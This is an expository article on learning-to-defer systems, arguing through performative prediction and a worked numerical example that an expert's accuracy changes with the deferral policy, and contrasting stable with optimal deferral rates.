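# Performative prediction as a model of experts who react to deferral policies

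## Deferral systems and the assumption of a fixed expert

In a deferral system, a machine decides some cases and passes the others to a human expert. On online platforms, for example, an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as violations, and human moderators review the rest. In payment fraud detection, software clears or blocks most purchases, and analysts review the small remainder. Learning to defer is the part of machine learning that trains such systems to send each case to the machine or the expert, whichever is likely to err less. The deferral policy is the learned rule that determines which cases go to the expert and with what information. The deferral rate, d, is the share of all cases that the policy sends to the expert.

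Designers usually measure the expert's accuracy once, before the system goes live, and build the policy around that measurement. But the policy may change the expert's accuracy. An analyst who used to see a random mix of purchases and now sees two hundred suspicious ones a day may become more or less accurate. Performative prediction is the theory of predictive models whose deployment changes the data later used to test and retrain them. Perdomo and colleagues founded it in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys its results. A traffic forecast is a familiar example, since drivers who hear that a road is empty switch to it and fill it. In a deferral system, the policy corresponds to the forecast, and the expert's answers are the data that change.

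### The loss and the optimal rule

Write x for what the machine receives about a case, an X-ray image for instance, and y for the correct label. A classifier f takes x and returns a label f(x). A rejector r takes x and returns 0 if the machine is to answer and 1 if the expert is. The expert's answer is m, which may be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count one for every wrong final answer and zero for every right one, which gives the combined zero-one loss:

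L(f, r) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{·} equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise, and E is the average over cases and the expert's answers to them. The rejector makes one of the two terms zero in every case, so L is the error rate of the machine and expert together.

The best possible system follows from looking at one x at a time. If the machine answers, it should give the most probable label, and it is then right with probability max P(y | x), the maximum running over the labels. If the expert answers, the answer is right with probability P(m = y | x). The system should therefore defer exactly when

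P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x),

that is, when the expert's chance of being right on x is at least the classifier's. The expert can win this comparison even against a perfect classifier, because the expert may know things that are not in x, such as the patient's history.

The rule compares two accuracies, so the model's low confidence alone does not justify deferral. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) illustrate this with skin cancer in *Predict Responsibly*. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on melanomas that lack pigment, and the doctor is right only 55% of the time. The model should answer these cases, however low its confidence, although a simple rule would hand them all to the doctor.

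Neural networks can't be trained on the zero-one loss directly, because it changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth loss. Their network has one output for each label and one for "defer", and it converts these outputs into probabilities that sum to one. The loss on a training case is −log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer). Minimizing the first term raises the probability of the correct label. The second term raises the probability of deferring, and it is present only when the expert's prediction m was correct. At the minimum, p(y) and p(defer) are proportional to P(y | x) and P(m = y | x), so picking the largest output reproduces the optimal rule. This property is called consistency. For each case, training uses only one recorded fact about the expert, whether the expert was right.

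### From one simulated expert to real readers

The idea that a machine may decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. In the approach that followed, called rejection learning, the designer sets a constant penalty for every case the machine declines and ignores what happens to the case afterwards. Madras and colleagues replaced the constant with the actual loss of whoever decides next, and showed that rejection learning is the special case in which that person's loss is the same on every case. They tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using a second trained classifier in place of the human. In one test they made this classifier unreliable on a subgroup by flipping 30% of its decisions there. The deferring models passed on fewer cases from that subgroup than rejection learning did, and the best of them outperformed both the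 second classifier and the machine working alone.

Much of the work since then has concerned the training loss. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews substitutes for the zero-one loss, from Mozannar and Sontag's through several successors in 2022 to losses, from 2023 onward, for systems that choose among several experts. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system that selects both an expert and the additional information to acquire for that expert, such as a retrieved document.

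Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, describe simulated readers as the standard in the field and present their study as the first on real medical images with human readings. They used Collab-CXR, a public collection of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without help from an AI model. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the labels and the unaided radiologists on 91.9%. Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. A version that could also show the radiologist the AI's output when deferring reached 97.5% while deferring about 38% of cases. The collection is small, and because no single radiologist had read enough of it, Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into one composite expert who matches no real radiologist. On two larger collections, where they simulated the AI's performance, ordinary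 learning to defer did beat both the AI and the human alone.

### Where the fixed expert enters

All of these methods need a training set of triples (x, y, m), where x is a case, y is its correct label and m is the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag assume that each m is drawn from a single distribution of expert answers, given the case. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write this distribution as P(m | x) and observe that most systems assume the expert's behaviour is fixed or stationary. Madras and colleagues had already stated the assumption explicitly, calling the human decision function "a fixed, unknown black-box". Montreuil and colleagues likewise describe the standard problem as having fixed experts, with training changing only the router.

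The formula for L implicitly assumes a fixed expert, meaning that the expert's answer to a given case does not depend on the deferral policy. The rejector r appears inside the brackets, where it determines whose error counts, but not in the distribution over which E takes the average. A designer can therefore change r from deferring one case in a hundred to deferring all of them, and the formula will still use the answers the expert gave when the data were collected.

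The assumption of a fixed expert is weaker than it may sound, because it allows the expert to be biased, inconsistent, or excellent on one kind of case and poor on another. It even allows accuracy to change over time. Mou and colleagues model a radiologist who tires during the day, with a separate distribution for each moment t, but their accuracy curve depends only on t, so sending the radiologist fewer cases would not flatten it. The assumption excludes any effect of the policy itself on the expert, whether from the number of cases, their mix or the way the system presents them. Advice is a partial exception, since Montreuil and colleagues let the expert's answer depend on the information that the policy supplies, though the answer to a given case with given information remains fixed.

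Assuming a fixed expert lets designers compute the error rate of any rejector from one set of triples, without deploying it. The assumption also keeps the optimal rule simple. The rule can treat each x separately only if deferring case A to the expert doesn't affect her accuracy on case B. If a hundred more cases make her careless with all of them, the value of deferring any one case depends on how many others the system defers, and comparing two probabilities is no longer enough to decide whether to defer it.

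In performative prediction terms, a deferral system has a response map, a function from each deployed policy to the distribution of expert answers it brings about. Assuming a fixed expert means assuming that this map is constant. Some recent authors reject that assumption. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise existing methods for treating humans as "static oracles with constant performance" and build a simulated expert who tires with each deferred case. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, note the common assumption that human performance is independent of the deferral policy. They challenge it with an experiment on 226 people, who did worse when the deferred cases came mostly from one class.

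A simulated expert reacts to a deferral policy only if someone programs it to. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's image experiments, the expert was a rule that always classified some categories correctly and guessed at random on the others, so workload could not affect it. Collab-CXR contains readings by human radiologists, but they come from a study of AI assistance in which no trained rejector chose which images the radiologists saw.

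### What happens after deployment

The assumption would matter less if the designer trained the system once and left it alone. In practice the data change and the system needs updating, which produces a loop. The current policy sends some cases to the expert. The system logs the expert's answers and, where the correct labels eventually arrive, whether each answer was right. The designer then refits the classifier and rejector to the accumulated log and deploys the new policy, which sends the expert a different selection of cases.

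The log has no m for the cases the machine kept, because the expert answers only those the system defers. Mou and colleagues faced this problem with a rejector that tracks the expert's recent record. In testing, the expert's correctness was available only on deferred cases, so the rejector had to carry the last observed value forward between deferrals.

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that learning to defer requires an expert answer for every training case. Their example is a team of fraud analysts who have time to review perhaps 5% of purchases and so cannot supply all those answers. The purchases the team does review are not a random sample either, since they are the ones on which the software was least certain. Leitão and colleagues conclude that a designer cannot use learning to defer to improve a deferral system that is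 already running, even one that learning to defer produced.

A model of the expert can partly make up for missing expert answers. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on a set of small photographs, using crdworkers' recorded labels to simulate an average annotator. They trained a model on 5,000 images to predict when this annotator errs, then used it to fill in the missing outcomes for 50,000 others. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, against 95.1% for a method that estimated the confidence of machine and expert separately and compared the two. Leitão and colleagues object that filling in works only if the answered cases resemble the unanswered ones. The photographs met this condition, but a deferral system violates it by design because it picks out unusual cases.

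A company could correct the selection of cases by paying its analysts to review a random sample of the purchases that the machine would otherwise decide itself. But the analysts would still be working under the current policy, with its workload and mix of cases. If their accuracy depends on those conditions, even a complete log shows only how accurate they are under that policy, and the designer wants to know how accurate they would be under the next one.

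Leitão and colleagues came close to this point in 2022. In a short passage on changing environments, they mention performative prediction, in which a system's actions influence its surroundings. Later in the same paragraph, they warn that the human decision-makers "may also change their behavior" as they learn new concepts, update their beliefs or come under outside influences, and they add that learning to defer accounts for none of these changes. They do not say outright that the assignment of cases causes the change in behavior, and people would learn under any system.

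### A running example

A small numerical example makes the consequences easier to follow. The system is hypothetical, and its numbers keep the arithmetic short.

Line up all the cases from the easiest for the machine to the hardest. The machine's probability of error rises evenly along the line, from 0 at one end to 0.5 at the other, where on a yes-or-no question the machine does no better than a coin. The policy defers the worst share d. The machine keeps the remaining share 1 − d, on which its error probability runs from 0 to (1 − d)/2 and so averages (1 − d)/4. Its contribution to the total error is the share times the average, (1 − d)²/4. The expert errs with probability h on every deferred case and contributes d · h. Together:

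total error = (1 − d)²/4 + d · h

Real experts find some cases harder than others, but this model gives the expert the same h on every deferred case. Because h alone describes the expert, any reaction to the policy must appear as a change in h.

The optimal rule is to defer every case on which the machine's error probability is at least h. That probability reaches h at the point 2h along the line, so the machine should keep the share 2h and defer the rest, which makes the best deferral rate d = 1 − 2h. Setting the derivative of the total error with respect to d, h − (1 − d)/2, to zero gives the same rate.

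Now suppose the designer runs a pilot in which the expert sees only a few cases a day, and finds that she errs on one in ten. With h = 0.1 the formula gives a deferral rate of 80%. The errors, as percentages of all cases, are these:

| Deferral rate | Machine's errors | Expert's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (machine alone) | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 16% | 2% | 18% |
| 40% | 9% | 4% | 13% |
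| 60% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| 80% | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| 100% (expert alone) | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The designer can thus promise 9% error, against 25% for the machine alone. That promise depends on the expert, who makes eight of every nine remaining errors. At a deferral rate of 80%, each percentage point on her error rate adds 0.8 points to the total, and if she errs on more than 30% of the cases she receives, the machine would do better alone. Total error also changes little near the table's best row. Going from 60% to 80% gives the expert a third more work and removes one error in every hundred cases, which is worthwhile only if the additional work doesn't change h.

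Retraining in this example means reading h off the log and setting d to 1 − 2h again. If the expert still errs on one case in ten under the heavy load, h matches the pilot and the formula gives 80% at this and every later retraining. If she errs on two in ten, the system has been making 17% errors instead of 9%, and the formula cuts the deferral rate to 60%, a load at which nobody has yet measured her error rate.

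## How an expert's accuracy comes to depend on the deferral policy

The fixed-expert formula has no place for an expert who errs on one case in ten during a quiet pilot and on two in ten when the cases pile up. Making room for her takes one change of notation. Write π for the deferral policy, meaning the rejector r together with whatever the system shows the expert when it defers. The response map replaces P(m | x) with P(m | x, π), the distribution of the expert's answers to case x while π is in force. The combined loss becomes

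L(f, π) = E_π[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

The terms inside the brackets are the same as before, but the subscript on E means that the average runs over the answers that π brings about. The rejector now affects the loss both by deciding whose errors count and by changing how often the expert errs.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) defines a deferring system as a triple (f, g, h) of classifier, policy function and human expert, and treats the expert as another predictor. A designer can therefore replace g with another policy and keep h. With a response map, the expert must be written as h_π, because their behaviour changes with the policy. The optimal rule also becomes circular, because it depends on the expert's chance of being right on x, which now depends on the policy that the rule should determine.

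To test whether an expert is fixed under this definition, an experimenter can give the expert a case that two policies would both defer, once under each policy. A fixed expert has the same chance of answering correctly both times, so a difference means the response map is not constant. Few experiments make this comparison exactly, but it is the standard for interpreting them.

P(m | x, π) is still a simplification because it depends only on the current policy, so it can't represent an expert who is tired from last month's policy. Modeling the simulated expert of Zhang and colleagues, whose accuracy changes with accumulated workload, requires a map that also depends on past workload.

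### Number, mix and message

A deferral policy can change an expert's answers through the number of cases it sends. A fraud analyst with 100 alerts in an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each, and with 400 she has a little over one. The mix of cases can also affect her answers, since the cases she has just seen shape what she expects of the next one. Finally, her answers can depend on what the system tells her, such as that the machine declined to answer or what it would have guessed.

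Changing the threshold usually changes at least two of these channels at once. In the running example, at a deferral rate of d, the deferred cases are those on which the machine's error probability runs from (1 − d)/2 to 0.5, so its average over them is (2 − d)/4. The machine would have erred on 45% of the deferred cases at a deferral rate of 20%, but on only 30% at a rate of 80%. Raising the rate from 20% to 80% therefore gives the expert four times as many cases, and those cases are on average easier for the machine. If her accuracy then changes, the designer can't tell from a before-and-after comparison which of the two changes was responsible. An experiment that varies one channel and holds the others fixed can separate their effects.

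### Changes that look like a response

A log of deferred cases gives one number about the expert, her error rate, which is the average of P(m ≠ y | x) over those cases. This rate can change for reasons unrelated to the response map.

An expert's accuracy can change through selection, when the policy sends her different cases but she works as she did before. Selection is easier to miss when her accuracy improves than when it falls. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023), 196 people each sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories such as airplane, bear and boat. One group worked on images drawn at random. Two other groups worked on images that a trained model had delegated because it estimated that a person was more likely to be right. People were right on 67.1% of the random images. On the delegated images, they were right 84.5% of the time if they knew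 about the delegation and 83.7% if they didn't. The model alone would have scored 60% on the delegated images.

Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gain to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task. On a seven-point scale, the two delegation groups averaged about 5.3 and the others 4.6. But the model had picked images that people tend to get right, so even an expert who did not react to the policy would have scored higher on them. The participants also rated their confidence after finishing the images, so a high rating may only mean that the task had gone well. Comparing the groups' accuracy on images that both received would separate the two explanations. Without that comparison, the 17-point gain is an upper limit on how much the participants' accuracy responded to delegation, and the selection of images may explain almost all of it.

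Outside drift is a change in the expert that would have happened under any policy. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy women they cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Suppose a hospital switches on a deferral system in the same month that a new staff rota moves mammogram reading from 8 a.m. to 11 a.m. In the log, readers will clear fewer healthy women than before, and the deferral system will look like the cause.

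The example is hard because a reader at eleven has usually read more cases than a reader at eight, and the policy controls the number of cases but not the hour. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, faced this problem with 2.9 million mammogram readings from the Norwegian screening programme. They compared readings by position in the batch and by batch size, adjusting for time of day, weekday and differences between individual radiologists. Estimating a response map from a deferral log would require the same adjustments.

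The right response to a drop in an expert's accuracy depends on the cause. The rejector that Mou and colleagues built defers less when the expert has been doing badly, which works well against outside drift. If the policy itself caused the drop, however, the expert reacts again to the adjusted policy.

In an outcome effect, the expert's answer alters the true label. Suppose a hospital model predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight and passes the unclear cases to a nurse. She flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without intervention. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. The next morning, the log shows 30 correct flags and 70 false alarms, so the nurse appears to have been right 30% of the time, although her judgement was right 60% of the time. P(m | x) has not changed, but the distribution of y has, because her answers led to treatment.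 A designer who relied on the log would stop sending patients to the nurse, even though her flags were helping to prevent deteriorations.

### When one class dominates the deferred cases

The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues comes close to testing one case under two policies, and it isolates the effect of the mix of deferred cases. They first trained three deferral methods to check whether such methods produce lopsided mixes. Selective Prediction defers the cases on which the classifier's highest class probability is lowest. Compare Confidence adds a second model that predicts human error, and defers the cases where the person's estimated advantage over the classifier is greatest. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together on a single loss. For each method, they set the threshold to reach a chosen coverage, the share of cases the machine keeps (1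 − d).

On a chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which appeared in only 3.21% of the training images. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred a tenth of all images but a much larger share of those with pneumothorax: 38.1% for Realizable Surrogate, 46% for Compare Confidence and 48.3% for Selective Prediction. A classifier trained on few examples of a class tends to have low confidence on that class, and low-confidence cases go to the expert.

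A rare class can be over-deferred and still make up a minority of what the expert sees. If pneumothorax is as rare in the test images as in training, those percentages imply that it makes up about 12% to 16% of the deferred set. The radiologist would see it four or five times as often as in the full stream, but most deferred images would still not show it. Even if the machine deferred a tenth of the stream and included every pneumothorax image, only a third of the deferred images would show pneumothorax. For a class to make up 90% of a deferred tenth, it must make up at least 9% of the whole stream.

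That can happen when a class is scarce in training and common in use. Pesenti and colleagues produced such cases by thinning out one class in the training data of three other collections, again at 90% coverage. On images of galaxies, the thinned class rose from 51.3% of the deferred set to 89.7% with Realizable Surrogate and from 53.2% to 91.2% with Selective Prediction. It rose less with Compare Confidence, from 45.9% to 67.4%. On a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, it rose from about half of the deferred set to about nine-tenths with all three methods.

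They then tested how such a mix affects people. They recruited 300 participants online and kept the 226 who had not left the browser tab more than once. Each participant classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, after reading that an AI model had judged it safer to involve a human on them. One group saw 75 of each kind, a second saw 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth, and a third saw 15 smooth and 135 non-smooth. All three groups' images came from the same pools of 135 smooth and 135 non-smooth galaxies. The participants were not told the proportions or whether their answers were right.

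People did worse on whichever class was common. Their accuracy on smooth images was 0.72 in the balanced group, 0.62 where smooth images dominated, and 0.79 where they were rare. The same pattern held for non-smooth images, where the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high in the balanced group as in the group that saw mostly non-smooth galaxies. Since every group had the same number of images and the same message, only the mix of smooth and non-smooth images can explain the difference. Accuracy also stayed level across the three blocks of 50 images, which is evidence against fatigue.

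The published averages allow a rough split between the effects of selection and response. The balanced group's accuracy was 0.75 overall and 0.72 on smooth images, which implies about 0.78 on non-smooth ones. An expert with those fixed accuracies would score 0.73 on a set that is 90% smooth, but the participants who were given such a set scored 0.65. So of the ten points between them and the balanced group, about two come from receiving more of the harder class and about eight from answering differently. In the group with mostly non-smooth images, the fixed expert would have scored 0.77, and the participants scored 0.66.

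The study's regression nonetheless shows no significant effect of condition on overall accuracy (p = 0.735). The regression weights the two classes equally, so gains on the rare class offset losses on the common one. A deferral system's loss instead weights each class by how often it occurs, and nine in ten deferred cases belong to the common class.

#### The test-taker's effect

Pesenti and colleagues attribute the result to the test-taker's effect, known mainly from multiple-choice exams. Students expect the correct answers to be spread over the options, so after marking "B" five times in a row they begin to doubt themselves, and some change a right answer. Similarly, a participant who expects a fair share of each kind of galaxy but keeps seeing smooth ones may start calling some of them non-smooth.

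The prevalence effect would predict lower accuracy on the rare class. In visual search, people miss targets more often when targets make up a tenth of the items or less, and researchers have observed this in simulated airport screening and in breast cancer screening. In the galaxy experiment, accuracy on the rare class instead rose for non-smooth images, and for smooth images the gain over the balanced group was not statistically significant. This may be because the participants got no feedback that would teach them the true proportions, so they could have kept expecting an even split through all 150 images. An analyst who later hears which alerts were genuine would learn that most are false, and could show the prevalence effect instead.

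Pesenti and colleagues found further evidence in the cases where a participant's answer differed from their previous one. In the two lopsided groups, the switch was less likely to be right the longer the preceding run of identical answers. The balanced group did not show this decline.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who judged each image on its merits would produce the same pattern. Suppose she is right on 75% of each class and 90% of the images she sees are smooth. She then answers "smooth" 70% of the time. A run of one is usually a single "non-smooth", and the switch back to "smooth" is right 96% of the time. A long run is nearly always a run of "smooth", and the switch that ends it is right only 25% of the time. Her switches are therefore right 75% of the time after a run of one and 46% after a run of three. With an even mix of classes, the figure is 75% after any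 run. This objection does not apply to the fall in accuracy on the common class, which compares images of the same class across groups. That fall also fits a mistaken expectation, because the extra errors pushed people's answers towards an even split.

Pesenti and colleagues call their evidence for the test-taker's effect inconclusive. The participants were lay people who had about four seconds per image. The researchers set the proportions by hand instead of running a policy, and they did not retrain a model on the answers, so the experiment shows one step of the loop between policy and expert.

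Trained readers may react differently to a lopsided mix of cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a design that could show this. Breast radiologists read a set of screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. They read the set without AI and then, after a six-week gap, with it. The study also had the original screening assessments of the same mammograms, so it can compare readings of the same cases under different mixes. However, years passed between the original assessments and the study readings, so factors other than the mix may also have changed.

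### What the expert is told

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports the earlier experiment on the message. The photographs came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, which often fire when no animal is there. An AI model decided whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred the 1% on which it was least reliable. The researchers chose 80 of these deferred photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Each of 198 people recruited online saw all 80, with 20 in each of four conditions: no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. Since each person saw all four conditions, and the assignment of photographs to conditions varied between people, differences in accuracy reflect the message rather than differences between the people or the photographs.

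People were right on 58.4% of the photographs when they got no message and on 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the message as a sign of difficulty and concentrated harder, and they suggest recording response times to test this.

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average across the conditions with and without the deferral note. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. The loss was larger than the gain because the same photographs tend to be hard for both people and the model. People already agreed with the model on most photographs that it classified correctly, so correct predictions could improve few answers.

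On those figures, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right on more than about 63% of the cases it defers. It was right on 57.7% of the deferred photographs in the whole test set. Showing the prediction would therefore still lower accuracy in use, but by about 0.7 points rather than the 1.8 in the balanced sample.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will carry over to other data, other uses or people with more expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs also took the survey. The deferral note helped both, though the messages interacted somewhat differently than they did for the lay participants.

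Hemmer and colleagues' experiment tests the effect of the message more cleanly than the effect of delegation itself, because the informed and uninformed groups drew on the same pool of delegated images. The informed group did 0.8 points better, a difference well within what chance could produce. With about 65 people in each group and the reported spread of scores, the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 points worse to 5 points better, which includes an effect as large as the 3.5 points in the Serengeti study.

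Clinicians reacted differently to a deferral message. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause may be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination, and each needs its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. With AI, about half of the clinicians saw a score for every possible cause. The others saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of the scores likely to mislead them. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score and some correct ones, which made up 11% of the hidden scores.

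On the diagnoses where the AI's score was likely to mislead, clinicians working without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% when they saw the misleading score, and was 55% when they saw the deferral message instead. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the kinds of error changed. Clinicians failed to treat 31% of the conditions that needed treatment when they worked without AI, and 42% when they saw the deferral message. The rate of unnecessary treatment was about the same, at 40% without AI and 41% with the message. A designer who tracked only accuracy might therefore have concluded that deferral did not affect the clinicians.

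Before starting the AI cases, these clinicians had to confirm that the AI might defer whether or not it predicted the condition. Jabbour and colleagues think that some still took a deferral as a sign of no disease, or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily than the one without. Missed treatments rose 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and 2 points among the 78 who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The cases without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness over the nine cases could account for some of the change.

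The message raised accuracy among lay people judging a single question, but it led clinicians to undertreat when they had several questions to answer and could see the AI's opinion on only some of them. A designer can't assume that a message will have the same effect in another system, or that it is harmless because accuracy is unchanged. The effect on total error also depends on the deferral rate. In the Serengeti system, which defers 1% of photographs, a 3.5-point change in expert accuracy changes overall accuracy by 0.035 points. In the running example, at a deferral rate of 80%, the same change would change overall accuracy by 2.8 points.

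### A response to load in the running example

The remaining channel is the number of cases, which the running example uses because the deferral rate d controls it directly. Accuracy can decline over a long task. Mou and colleagues examined CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs labelled by online workers, and identified nine annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although all nine had passed the attention checks. These nine were singled out because they declined, so they don't represent the typical annotator, but they show that accuracy can fall within a session of about 200 easy images.

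The simplest response map for load is a straight line:

h(d) = 0.1 + k · d

Here h(d) is the expert's error rate on deferred cases when the system defers the share d. The 0.1 is her error rate in the pilot, when she saw only a few cases a day. The number k is her reaction to load, meaning how much her error rate would rise if the system went from deferring almost nothing to deferring everything. With k = 0, her error rate stays fixed, as in the previous calculations. A negative k would mean she improves with practice.

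| Deferral rate | h with k = 0 | h with k = 0.125 | h with k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| 40% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 60% | 10% | 17.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 22.5% | 35% |

The middle value, k = 0.125, gives the expert's 20% error rate at 80% deferral. It also supplies the missing error rate of 17.5% for the 60% deferral rate after retraining. With k = 0.25, her error rate at 80% deferral is 30%, and at any higher error rate the machine would do better alone. Values above 0.4 would make her less accurate than a coin flip if every case were deferred to her, so the interesting range is 0 to 0.4.

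The straight line is a simplification. An expert's accuracy may hold steady up to some number of cases a day and then drop quickly, in which case a single k would overstate her reaction below that number and understate it above. The line also ignores the mix of cases, although in the example a higher deferral rate brings in cases that are easier for the machine and perhaps for her as well. The pilot measures only the 0.1 and provides no information about k.

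## Performative stability and performative optimality of a deferral policy

Suppose the expert in the running example reacts to load with k = 0.25, and the designer doesn't know it. The designer relies on the pilot, defers 80% of cases and expects a total error of 9%. Under that load, the expert errs on 30% of the cases she receives. Her errors come to 24% of all cases and the machine's still come to 1%, for a total of 25%, which is no better than the machine alone.

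The same policy has an error rate of 9% on the answers the expert gave during the pilot and 25% on the answers she gives once the policy is running. Performative prediction defines these two error rates separately.

### The definitions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the founding paper *Performative Prediction*, describe a model by its parameters θ. Deploying the model produces data z with distribution D(θ), and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on one data point. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

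PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters θ appear twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the distribution of the data. The decoupled performative risk separates these two roles by letting one model produce the data and another make the predictions:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ ℓ(z; θ′) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

The decoupled performative risk DPR(θ, θ′) is the loss of θ′ on the data that θ produces, so PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). A model θ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θ produces, so θ′ = θ minimises DPR(θ, θ′). A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data it produces. The optimal model is also the designer's choice in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the designer moves first and correctly anticipates the reaction.

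For a deferral policy π, a data point is a triple (x, y, m) of case, correct label and expert's answer, and only m reacts to the policy. The combined loss L(f, π), averaged over the answers that π brings about, is already the performative risk. For the decoupled risk, keep the answers that the expert gave under π, but let another policy π′ decide which of them to use:

DPR(π, π′) = E_π[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} · 1{r′(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r′(x) = 1} ]

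A deferral policy π is stable if it sends x to the expert exactly when P(m = y | x, π) ≥ max P(y | x). This is the usual optimal rule, except that the expert's accuracy is measured under π itself. If the response map is constant, the stable and optimal policies coincide, and ordinary learning to defer finds them.

Deferral resembles a special case of performative prediction called outcome performativity, in which predictions change people's outcomes but not their features. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that this case also requires locality, meaning that each person's outcome depends only on the prediction made about that person. An expert who reacts to her workload violates locality, because her answer on one X-ray depends on how many others the policy sent her. This violation makes the optimal deferral policy differ from the stable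 one.

### Promised, realised, stable and optimal error

In the running example the deferral rate describes the whole policy. The error of a policy with rate d, computed from the answers the expert gave at rate c, is

DPR(c, d) = (1 − d)²/4 + d · h(c), with h(c) = 0.1 + 0.25c

Each row of this table uses the answers given under one deployed rate, and the middle columns give the total error that three rates would have on those answers.

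| Rate in force when the expert answered | Her error rate | Error at a rate of 40% | Error at 53.3% | Error at 80% | Best rate on these answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% (pilot) | 10% | 13.0% | 10.8% | 9.0% | 80% |
| 40% | 20% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 17.0% | 60% |
| 53.3% | 23.3% | 18.3% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 53.3% |
| 80% | 30% | 21.0% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 40% |

The designer's 9% is in the top row, which holds the pilot's answers. A policy's performative risk is the entry whose row and column both match its rate: 17.0% at a rate of 40%, 17.9% at 53.3% and 25.0% at 80%. The 53.3% rate is stable because it is the best rate for the answers experts give under it. The 40% rate has the lowest performative risk of any rate, but it isn't stable, because a 60% rate would do better on the answers experts give under the 40% rate.

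| Policy | Deferral rate | Expert's error rate | Machine's errors | Expert's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-expert policy, as promised | 80% | 10% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Fixed-expert policy, as realised | 80% | 30% | 1.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Stable policy | 53.3% | 23.3% | 5.4% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
| Optimal policy | 40% | 20% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 17.0% |

No deferral rate could have achieved the predicted 9% error, because the lowest possible total error with this expert is 17%. Most of the avoidable error comes from assuming that the expert is fixed. Replacing the policy chosen under that assumption with the stable one removes 7.1 points of error, and replacing the stable policy with the optimal one removes another 0.9.

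### Why the stable policy defers too much

To find the stable rate, hold the expert's error rate at h(c) and choose the d that minimises DPR(c, d). As with a fixed expert, the minimum lies where (1 − d)/2 equals the expert's error rate. Then set c = d, because the answers must come from the policy itself:

(1 − d)/2 = h(d)

The left side is the machine's error probability on the next case to be deferred, and the right side is the expert's. With h(d) = 0.1 + 0.25d, they are equal at d = 0.8/1.5 ≈ 53.3%.

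To find the optimal rate, minimise PR(d) = (1 − d)²/4 + d · h(d). Now h changes along with d, and the derivative has one more term:

(1 − d)/2 = h(d) + d · h′(d)

Here h′(d) = k = 0.25 is the slope of the expert's error rate. The solution is d = 40%, where the machine would err on 30% of the next cases in line. The expert would err on only 20% of them, but taking them would also add errors on her other cases, at a rate of 10 for every 100 cases added. The stable condition does not count these added errors.

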